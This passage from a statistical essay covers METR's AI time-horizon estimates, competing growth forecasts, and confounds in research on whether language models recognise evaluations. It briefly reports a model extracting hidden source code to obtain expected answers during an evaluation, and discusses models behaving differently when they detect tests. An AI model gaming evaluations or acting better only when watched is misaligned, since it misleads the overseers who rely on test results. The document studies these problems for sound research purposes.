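2. For the 80% horizon, set 0.5^(*t*/*h*) = 0.8.
3. Taking logarithms gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, which is about 0.322.

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR's estimate is 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the estimates.

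This model is appealingly simple, with one adjustable number per agent where METR's has two. Its explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, and an agent that fails any step fails the task. But Ord had only laid the curves over METR's published charts for six agents, where they fitted some better than METR's curves and others worse, and he asked for a formal statistical comparison.

### A chance of failure that falls during the task

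Gus Hamilton carried one out in early 2026, using a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is *p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is below 1, in which case an agent that has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in each later minute.

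Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), reports that Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The AI results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis. The better fit alone wouldn't have been convincing because, as Ord notes, a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The low estimates across AI models are good evidence against a constant rate, though somewhat weaker than the number of models suggests, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks.

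Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one. The two fitted about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead.

They can still give very different answers away from the middle. The table applies the formulas to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of passing an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
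| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |
| Logistic, β = 0.73 | 9 minutes | 7 seconds | 18% |

Ord writes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic curve's figure. The formulas suggest that this ratio depends heavily on the fitted slopes. In the table, the Weibull figure is about a twelfth of the logistic figure when β is 1. It is nearly half when β is 0.73, the value at which the two curves also agree at 80%. The gap would be twentyfold only if the fitted curves already disagreed at 80%.

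Ord's broader conclusion, that nobody knows the 99% horizons, doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Ord favoured the constant-rate curve in May 2025 but leaned towards the Weibull by February 2026, and their 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of about 17. The data don't favour the Weibull over the logistic, but Ord prefers it because it is more plausible in advance.

The rows that analysts use also don't show directly whether an agent becomes more reliable as it works. They record whether an attempt passed but not when it went wrong, so analysts have to infer the failure rate during a task by comparing short tasks with long ones. In 2025, Ord raised a related worry about the human results: if each person has a constant failure rate but some people are better than others, the group's combined success rate will fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts. The same would happen to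 a single agent if tasks of equal length varied in difficulty, and GPT-5's results show that they do. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could therefore produce a *k* below 1, even if the agent never became more reliable within any of them. Transcripts showing where each attempt failed could help separate the two explanations.

### Four growth curves and one milestone

Forecasts need a second curve, for how agents' abilities change over time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four shapes for this curve, using the kind of model examiners use to score tests. The model gives each agent an ability score and each task a difficulty score. Difficulty tends to rise with the time humans take to complete a task, but it can differ between tasks that take them equally long.

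All four shapes fitted about equally well, judged by how accurately they predicted results left out of the fit. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart:

| Growth in ability | Average forecast for one-month tasks | Average forecast for 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
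| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none given |

Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The power-law and quadratic curves grow faster than that, and the saturating curve levels off. Moss chose 125 years because forecasts of when AI could automate coding use that figure.

The average forecast dates across the three rising curves differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The intervals overlap, but each is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from Moss's starting assumption.

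A commenter from METR objected that the main analysis left out the earliest models, and that the alternatives to exponential growth would fit worse with those models included. They were missing partly because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Moss combined the old and new files and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none smoothly followed a visible bend in the older data.

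A different curve can fit much better than METR's exponential if the analyst measures fit differently. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the horizons of 15 leading models with a curve that levels off. On that curve, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a doubling from one minute to two like a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues measured error on the horizon itself, where the few largest values dominate. By that measure, their curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

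New results soon contradicted this curve. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling when its growth begins to slow. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above five hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 4 February 2026. Sixteen days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After a later correction, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above five hours.

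That result rules out one early ceiling, but it doesn't establish that growth will stay exponential. In Ge and colleagues' second model, the basic abilities of language models and their trained reasoning level off at different times. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, by which time METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show that forecasts are fragile, and the failure of their own simpler curve supports that claim.

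### The dispute over 80% horizons

The same post by Moss made a second claim, that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. It turned on two possible meanings of "80% success":

- **Typical:** the agent passes 80% of its attempts at a task of average difficulty for its length.
- **Marginal:** the agent passes 80% of its attempts at tasks picked at random from those of that length.

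Suppose an agent passes a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time. It might pass an easy one-hour task 98% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, so it would pass 64% of attempts on an equal mix of the two. The hard task lowers the pass rate by more than the easy task can raise it, so the marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported. Moss argued that METR was reporting roughly the typical figure, but that anyone using an agent would care about the marginal one.

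A commenter from METR replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all attempts on all tasks and never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it can't calculate the typical horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but maintained that METR's figure doesn't clearly match the marginal definition either, because METR doesn't explicitly average over tasks of different difficulty.

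METR's argument is stronger. Variation in difficulty already affects which attempts pass and fail, so it flattens a logistic curve fitted to every attempt. The curve might have the wrong shape, but it estimates how often the agent passes tasks of each length, which is the marginal definition. Nguyen and Fithian also define the time horizon this way, as an average over tasks of a given human time.

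It was still unclear why Moss's marginal figures were so low. Another commenter, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that also used the marginal definition. For recent leading AI models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

The statistician suggested that the difference came from a field in METR's data file called "human_source". Its value is "baseline" if METR timed people completing the task and "estimate" if someone judged how long it would take. Moss's model used both kinds of time without distinguishing them. The statistician had handled them separately and defined the horizon using only the tasks METR had timed.

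Suppose a task that would take a human three hours is estimated to take one. Agents will fail it more often than they fail other one-hour tasks, so the model will treat it as an unusually hard one-hour task. Many such errors would make difficulty seem to vary more than it does, and greater variation lowers the marginal 80% horizon, possibly by a lot. The variation in Moss's model is large, with a sizable share of tasks as hard for agents as tasks 22 times longer.

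Moss hadn't looked closely at how METR produced the times, and agreed that the explanation was plausible. It is still unconfirmed, because neither of them reported rerunning Moss's model with the two kinds of task separated, and the two models also differed in other ways. Still, the file contained information that might have prevented the problem, under a name that the statistician admitted was not very clear.

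### How much METR's own choices matter

In March 2026 METR published Barry's test of its statistical model, shortly after correcting an error in that model. The error involved regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values. METR's code penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AI models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

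Barry then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length, including survival curves like Ord's and Hamilton's and several methods that assume no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of two. The estimates for most other models varied less. Those for Opus 4.6 varied most because it passed so many of the tasks that few were hard enough to help locate where its success rate falls.

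One of Barry's experiments shows how indirect the estimate had become. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

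Barry fitted each method with a family of similar tasks left out, then tested how well it predicted results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each agent, which seems to add more noise than information.

The choice of tasks made a larger difference for Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry traced this drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, a group of five long machine-learning tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed between 0% and 50%.

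Training on the answers could be one explanation. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks also require the agent to optimize something, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Barry thinks the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

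The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated times are within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to lengthen the measured horizons of the best models. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high, so an agent that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

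Nobody can remove the errors without knowing the true times. Barry instead added further random errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to guess what they would be with no errors. This method, called SIMEX, relies on the trend continuing where there are no data. The results for Opus 4.6 were:

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
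| METR's corrected model | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

An analyst could defend 5 hours 20 minutes if they wanted a low figure, or METR's published number if they wanted a high one. The second row is a thought experiment that changes the data, so no one should use it as an estimate. The other rows are reasonable analyses and form a small specification curve for one result.

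Even so, all the figures fit within METR's published uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample, so the width reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the set.

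Barry concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical model. The intervals support this view, since they are much wider than the spread across the curves. But they only partly capture the uncertainty from task choice, because resampling the existing tasks shows what would happen with a different mixture of similar tasks, not how agents would do on kinds of work that METR never included.

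### The middle of the range and the trend

Most of these disagreements concern very easy tasks, very hard tasks or the future. The analyses agree fairly well on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where agents pass some and fail others. Moss's linear model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for the same period. METR's first paper estimated seven months from a longer period that included older models.

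The trend is also robust to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) replaced METR's single time for each task with a range of plausible ones, and every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But accounting for people who failed a task raised the individual horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because METR's averages include only the people who succeeded. Barry's adjustment moves the horizons in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether a full correction for errors in the human times would raise or lower them.

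Such errors don't always change the doubling time, because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that was proportionally larger for longer tasks would change it. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This can't be tested with the public data.

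Nguyen and Fithian also found a problem in the middle range. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, they found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

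Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both models did better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a better fit to the rows used for fitting. The gains came mainly from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the curves almost coincide within the range of the tasks.

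They also found that METR's horizons, once rescaled, closely track a simpler measure of ability from their model. METR's chart may therefore reliably show which agents are more capable, and by how much, even where its figures in minutes or hours are inaccurate.

### Where the tasks run out

Newer models have moved beyond the range METR can measure well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than about 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the longest tasks are few and that their human completion times are more often estimated instead of measured. The statistician in the exchange with Moss said that something like 5 of the 30 longest tasks have measured times.

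What counts as a pass has become another analysis choice. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reported that the model's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An analyst could count such an attempt as a failure, exclude it, or accept it as a pass. Anyone who reuses only the pass/fail column needs to know which of these METR did.

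By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were describing this as a general problem for METR's evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Re-analysing the old results can't solve it, because the missing evidence is about tasks that nobody has run.

The same is true of very high reliability. At 99% success, a few hundred attempts would produce only a handful of failures, and one broken task could account for several of them. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not reporting a 99% horizon, and says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Long forecasts need new tasks that take humans a long time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the present range. If the relationship became flat again, as it is between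 2 and 30 minutes, agents could go from 30-hour tasks to much longer ones with little improvement in ability. If it became steeper, horizons could stop growing while agents continued to improve.

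## When the prompts differ in more than the property being studied

METR's choice of tasks makes it easy to compare short tasks with long ones, but a reused dataset is rarely designed for the new question. Prompts with the property being studied usually come from different sources than prompts without it, so the two groups also differ in topic, length, format and difficulty. Any of these differences could explain why models respond differently to the two groups.

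### A gap in refusals that comes from the mix of tasks

Suppose now that 15 of the invented archive's 30 tasks are about computer security and 15 are about office work, which gives 600 transcripts of each type. Signs of a test, or cues, are common in the security tasks and rare in the office tasks:

| Task type | Refusals with cues | Refusals without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 144 of 480 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
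| Office | 6 of 120 (5%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| Both together | 150 of 600 (25%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

Models refuse 30% of security tasks and 5% of other tasks, with or without cues. Across the whole archive, however, they refuse 25% of the time with cues and 10% without, because security tasks make up 80% of the transcripts with cues but only 20% of those without. The gap equals the difference in the share of security tasks multiplied by the difference in refusal rates: (0.8 − 0.2) × (30 − 5) = 15 percentage points.

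If the transcripts were independent, a standard test on the pooled rates would give a p-value below one in a billion, even though the whole gap comes from the mix of tasks.

An uneven mix can reverse an effect. Suppose cues lower the refusal rate in both task types, from 35% to 30% for security and from 10% to 5% for office work. With the same numbers of transcripts, the pooled rates would be 25% with cues and 15% without, so cues would seem to raise the refusal rate by 10 points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

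The usual fix is to stratify, which means comparing transcripts only within the same task type and then averaging the differences. In the table, the difference is zero for both task types, so the average is also zero.

The stratified security comparison has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, because only 120 of the 1,200 transcripts are security transcripts without cues. Each task has 40 transcripts, so those 120 may come from just three tasks, which would make the true margin wider.

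Stratifying also works only for differences that the archive records. If the security tasks with cues are harder than those without, and nobody measured difficulty, the comparison within security tasks is still confounded. The researcher shouldn't stratify by anything a refusal can change, such as the number of messages in a run, since refusing tends to end a run early.

### Combinations that never occur

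Stratifying requires transcripts with and without cues in each group. Suppose instead that every security transcript contains a cue and no office transcript does, and that models refuse 30% of the security tasks and 5% of the office tasks. The data would fit equally well if the cues caused the whole 25-point difference, if the topic caused all of it, or if the cues lowered refusals by 10 points while the topic raised them by 35.

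A regression, which estimates several influences at once, can't separate the effect of the cues from the effect of the security tasks either, even with ten times as many transcripts, because the column that marks cues is identical to the column that marks security tasks. Software will often drop one column and attribute the whole gap to the other.

The problem is easier to overlook when only one of the four combinations is missing. Suppose the archive has office tasks with and without cues, but every security task has a cue. Models refuse 30% of the security tasks, and cues make no difference to how often they refuse the office tasks. A regression that assumes cues have the same effect on both kinds of task will estimate no effect. But the archive contains no evidence about security tasks without cues. Models might have refused 30% of those too, which would mean cues have no effect, or only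 5%, which would mean cues cause most of the refusals on security tasks.

A researcher can count the transcripts in each combination in a few minutes, before looking at any refusals. If a combination has no transcripts, the researcher has to narrow the question or run the models again.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Research on evaluation awareness shows how hard these confounds are to avoid. If models can tell tests from real use, they might behave better in tests, which would make safety evaluations misleading. To study this, researchers need examples of both. The obvious choices are benchmark prompts and users' conversations, but these differ in almost every way.

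Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe how that team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The upper bound for people was about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

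These scores support the paper's title in a practical sense, because a model that recognises tests by their multiple-choice format can still recognise tests, and could behave differently in them. The scores are much weaker evidence that models understand what a request is for. The difference matters to evaluators because they could stop a model from recognising tests by format if they rewrote their prompts as ordinary messages, but this wouldn't work on a model that can infer the purpose of a request.

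### Separating format from purpose

Other researchers look for evaluation awareness in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate test prompts from real ones based on these activations. Devbunova suspected that such probes were detecting the prompts' format, and built a dataset that includes both test and real prompts in each of two formats.

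The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user prompts. Devbunova therefore selected user prompts to match the benchmark questions in length, which left 1,076 of each. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions.

One probe had the usual training, on benchmark-format tests and casual user prompts only. Another trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

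| Prompts | Source | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | ShareGPT user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | ShareGPT prompts, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe sorted prompts almost entirely by format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the benchmark layout rather than formality.

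Devbunova takes the last column as a sign that a probe can learn the concept of evaluation once format no longer predicts the answer, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Every real-use prompt comes from ShareGPT, and no test prompt does. Devbunova also found that neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, which is another reason to doubt Devbunova's interpretation. The experiment shows convincingly that the usual probe is weak, at least in this one model, but it doesn't establish what the better probe detects.

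### Signals that remain after controlling for format

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* by asking open-weight models directly whether prompts came from a test. On chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' dataset, the best of 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best of 32 reached 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

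Nayan and colleagues also found an internal signal that persisted when prompts were reworded. They trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and tested it on reworded versions of prompts it hadn't seen. Rewording cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that rewording disrupts the models' answers but not their internal distinction between tests and real use.

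*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines the same part of SAD, where the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are requests from real users. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël shuffled the labels, it scored 0.515, so the method itself didn't produce the high score. Noël analysed the original wording, but rewording the prompts without changing their meaning probably preserves much of the difference. A probe could therefore score 0.98 without detecting anything about evaluation.

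In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained their probes on a cleaner contrast, using 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair presented the other party as a real user, and the second presented it as "an AI evaluator". In all six models they studied, the probe at the best layer separated WildChat conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. They also tested probes pointing in random directions as a control, and report that the separation was specific to the trained probes.

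The training pairs were clean, but the test prompts came from two very different sources. Among the MASK questions alone, the probe scores barely predicted which questions would lead a model to remark on being in a test, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. Such remarks were rare, which makes a high correlation harder to get, but a weak correlation is also what we would expect if the probes mostly separate the two sources.

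The best evidence for a remaining signal comes from changing the activations. Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of four models in the "evaluator" direction, and the models' scores for remarks about tests rose by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In a similar experiment by Nayan and colleagues, shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random shifts of the same size did not.

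These experiments keep the prompts the same, so they avoid confounds from differences between prompts. They show that some internal direction linked to evaluation affects what models do. But a direction built from prompts containing the word "evaluator" may partly encode the word itself, and a probe's score on ordinary prompts may still reflect where those prompts came from.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

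Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the internal signal gets stronger in larger models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found uneven and sometimes inverse trends within model families. Manek also found that in two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer with the clearest signal moves from late in the network to early as models get larger.

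Noël shows that differences in prompt wording could produce such a disagreement. These probes compare activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that suggest real use, and each research team chooses its own wording. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text in every pair. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Keeping the same test announcement and changing only the real-use framing moved the correlation from 0.94 to −0.82.

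The differences between pairs are mostly real effects of wording, because each pair gave much the same trend when Noël calculated it separately on two halves of the scoring prompts. Without that check, a correlation across four models would normally be too noisy to trust. Two other model families also showed trends in both directions.

Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better than Manek's in Noël's re-analysis. Picking the best layer inflates any probe's score, but correcting for this only lowered Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation with model size from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't rerun their 15 models with other wordings, so the trend could still depend on the prompts. Manek's result held up less well because several layers have almost equally strong signals. Resampling the prompts moved the "clearest" layer across about a quarter of the network in a typical case, so it is impossible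 to tell whether that layer shifts with model size.

Larger models may also rely on different cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with under 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In models with around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and roughly 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out that someone was testing a particular ability.

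A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and larger models are better at writing sophisticated explanations. Singh and Chaudhary also tested the models more directly by removing test-like wording from the prompts. This changed 47% to 60% of the classifications in the three smallest models and 39% to 48% in the three largest. The difference is consistent with models gradually relying less on surface wording as they get larger, although wording still mattered a great deal in the largest models.

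Format therefore explains much of the evaluation awareness measured in small open models, though it seems to explain somewhat less as model size increases. None of these comparisons includes the leading commercial models, which may depend even less on format. But format would also confound a stronger result from those models unless the prompts were better controlled.

### Which model wrote the transcript

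Li and colleagues tested leading commercial models by running each one through the evaluations to generate new transcripts. Needham and colleagues had shown every model the same stored transcripts, so a model was often judging another model's behaviour. Li and colleagues wanted the transcripts to reflect the tested model's own behaviour, and they suspected that which model produced a transcript affects how much it looks like a test.

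To check this, they took real-use transcripts from six models and had each model rate about 50 transcripts from each of the six for how much they resembled a test. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, though it shouldn't have mattered, since none of the transcripts came from a test. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. Judges rated their own model family almost the same as other families, so the effect had little to do with models recognising their own transcripts.

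Fresh runs solve only half of this problem. The new test transcripts all come from the tested model, but public collections of real use contain transcripts written by a mixture of models, so the author model still varies with the label. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the fresh transcripts with real-use transcripts from the same model family. When none exist, as with an unreleased model, they offer a statistical adjustment, which they describe as pragmatic and without known error bounds. Having the tested model rewrite the last few messages of a real conversation didn't remove the author model's influence.

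On the new transcripts, 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 before adjustment, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. This is good evidence that current models can separate the two collections, but it isn't a clean measure of whether they understand a conversation's purpose. For example, about 44% of the real-use transcripts come from agents, compared with 24% of the test transcripts, so a model would do slightly better than chance by guessing that every chat is a test and every agent transcript is real use.

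### Do signs of a test change behaviour?

A model that can recognise a test may still behave as it would outside one. Findings differ on how much recognition matters. Heidari and colleagues review one study in which thoughts about being in a test raised refusals in the model Kimi K2.5, and another that found only limited effects in open models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which both the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

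The AgentHarm file path mentioned earlier is an example. Meng, Huang and colleagues (*Introducing Docent*, 2025) found it using Docent, their tool for searching and editing agent transcripts. An agent tried to open a missing file and got an error message containing a path with the folders "benchmark/harmful_tools/". It then refused to help the user plagiarise a short story. When the team changed those folders to "tools/" in the stored transcript and let the agent continue from there, it no longer refused.

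Editing one message gives much better evidence than comparing old runs in which the agent saw the path with old runs in which it didn't. An agent sees the path only if it looks for a missing file, so the runs in which it saw the path also contain an error, and the agent may have worked differently in them. Dubois and colleagues therefore count error messages as part of the context people should understand before analysing existing logs.

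The edit still removed both "benchmark" and "harmful", so the agent may have refused because it recognised a test or because the folder name described its tools as harmful. Trying "benchmark/tools/" and "harmful_tools/" as well would separate the two explanations. Each version would need several runs, since a single switch from refusing to helping could be ordinary variation.

AgentHarm allows a further check because each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, according to Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*. If the word "benchmark" also made agents refuse the harmless tasks, the content of the request couldn't be the cause.

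An experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows why a prompt with a cue should be compared with prompts containing other cues, not only with the same prompt without it. They gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The drop wasn't specific to tests, so the first two figures alone don't show that models behave better because they know about a test. Perhaps both statements led the models to take the request more seriously.

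### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have four main ways to deal with prompts that differ in several respects:

| Remedy | Possible with stored outputs alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched subsets | Yes | Can match only on recorded features, and discards data |
| Paired rewrites | No | Rewriting can change more than intended |
| Crossed designs | Only if every combination is already present | Need many runs, and some combinations are unnatural |
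| Negative controls | Often | Reveal a problem without fixing it |

**Matched subsets** keep only records that are alike in the features that might confound the comparison. In the invented archive, the researcher could draw 120 transcripts with cues and 120 without from each task type. The refusal rate would then be about 17.5% in both groups, but the analysis would use only 480 of the 1,200 transcripts. Stratifying removes the same confound without discarding the rest. Matching is more useful for features that take many values, such as length.

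Paired rewrites change only one feature of a prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such edits to test explanations of models' behaviour. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often a model misstated the function's range. The study also collected edits that seemed promising enough to test but changed the behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, so an explanation that seems convincing from reading transcripts can be wrong.

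Rewriting prompts can introduce new confounds. When DeepSeek-V3 turned user prompts into multiple-choice questions for Devbunova, it sometimes also filled in an answer. The usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten prompts as tests when those answers were present and about 94% after Devbunova removed them, so the accidental answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

Even careful rewording can change results. Nayan and colleagues had a language model pick the best of three neutral paraphrases for each SAD prompt. The new wording significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models and shifted different models in opposite directions. A good design therefore includes a rewrite that leaves the studied property unchanged. For AgentHarm, this could mean replacing "benchmark" with another ordinary folder name. If that also stops the refusals, "benchmark" probably caused them. But if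 changing an unrelated folder name has the same effect, the cause may be the editing itself.

**Crossed designs** combine every version of one feature with every version of another, as Devbunova and Noël did. They can show whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. Noël's results suggest that researchers should vary the wording of a cue as well as the tasks around it. On the more favourable of Noël's estimates, ranking models reliably would take nine or ten wordings, and adding test questions to a single wording would hardly help. Crossing can also produce unnatural prompts. For example, a request for help with a personal message doesn't make a natural multiple-choice question. Devbunova rewrote only the prompts that suited a benchmark format.

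A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect. Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts under different labels and found that the compliance rate differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.83. This shows that their software didn't create the large differences between framings. This control may understate how much results normally vary on harmful requests, where models are less consistent.

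Real use can provide a baseline too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar, except on one evaluation that tried to get around the model's safeguards. Without the rate from real use, readers might have taken every such remark as a sign that the evaluation was unrealistic. The developers add that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

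Noël's word counter is probably the most useful negative control for old data because it needs only the prompts and their labels. In the invented archive, the researcher could delete the cues from the transcripts and train the counter to predict which transcripts had contained them. It would predict this accurately because words such as "password" and "exploit" identify the security tasks. The researcher would then know, before calculating any refusal rates, that the groups differ in more than cues.

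## Which records are in the dataset, and how many are independent

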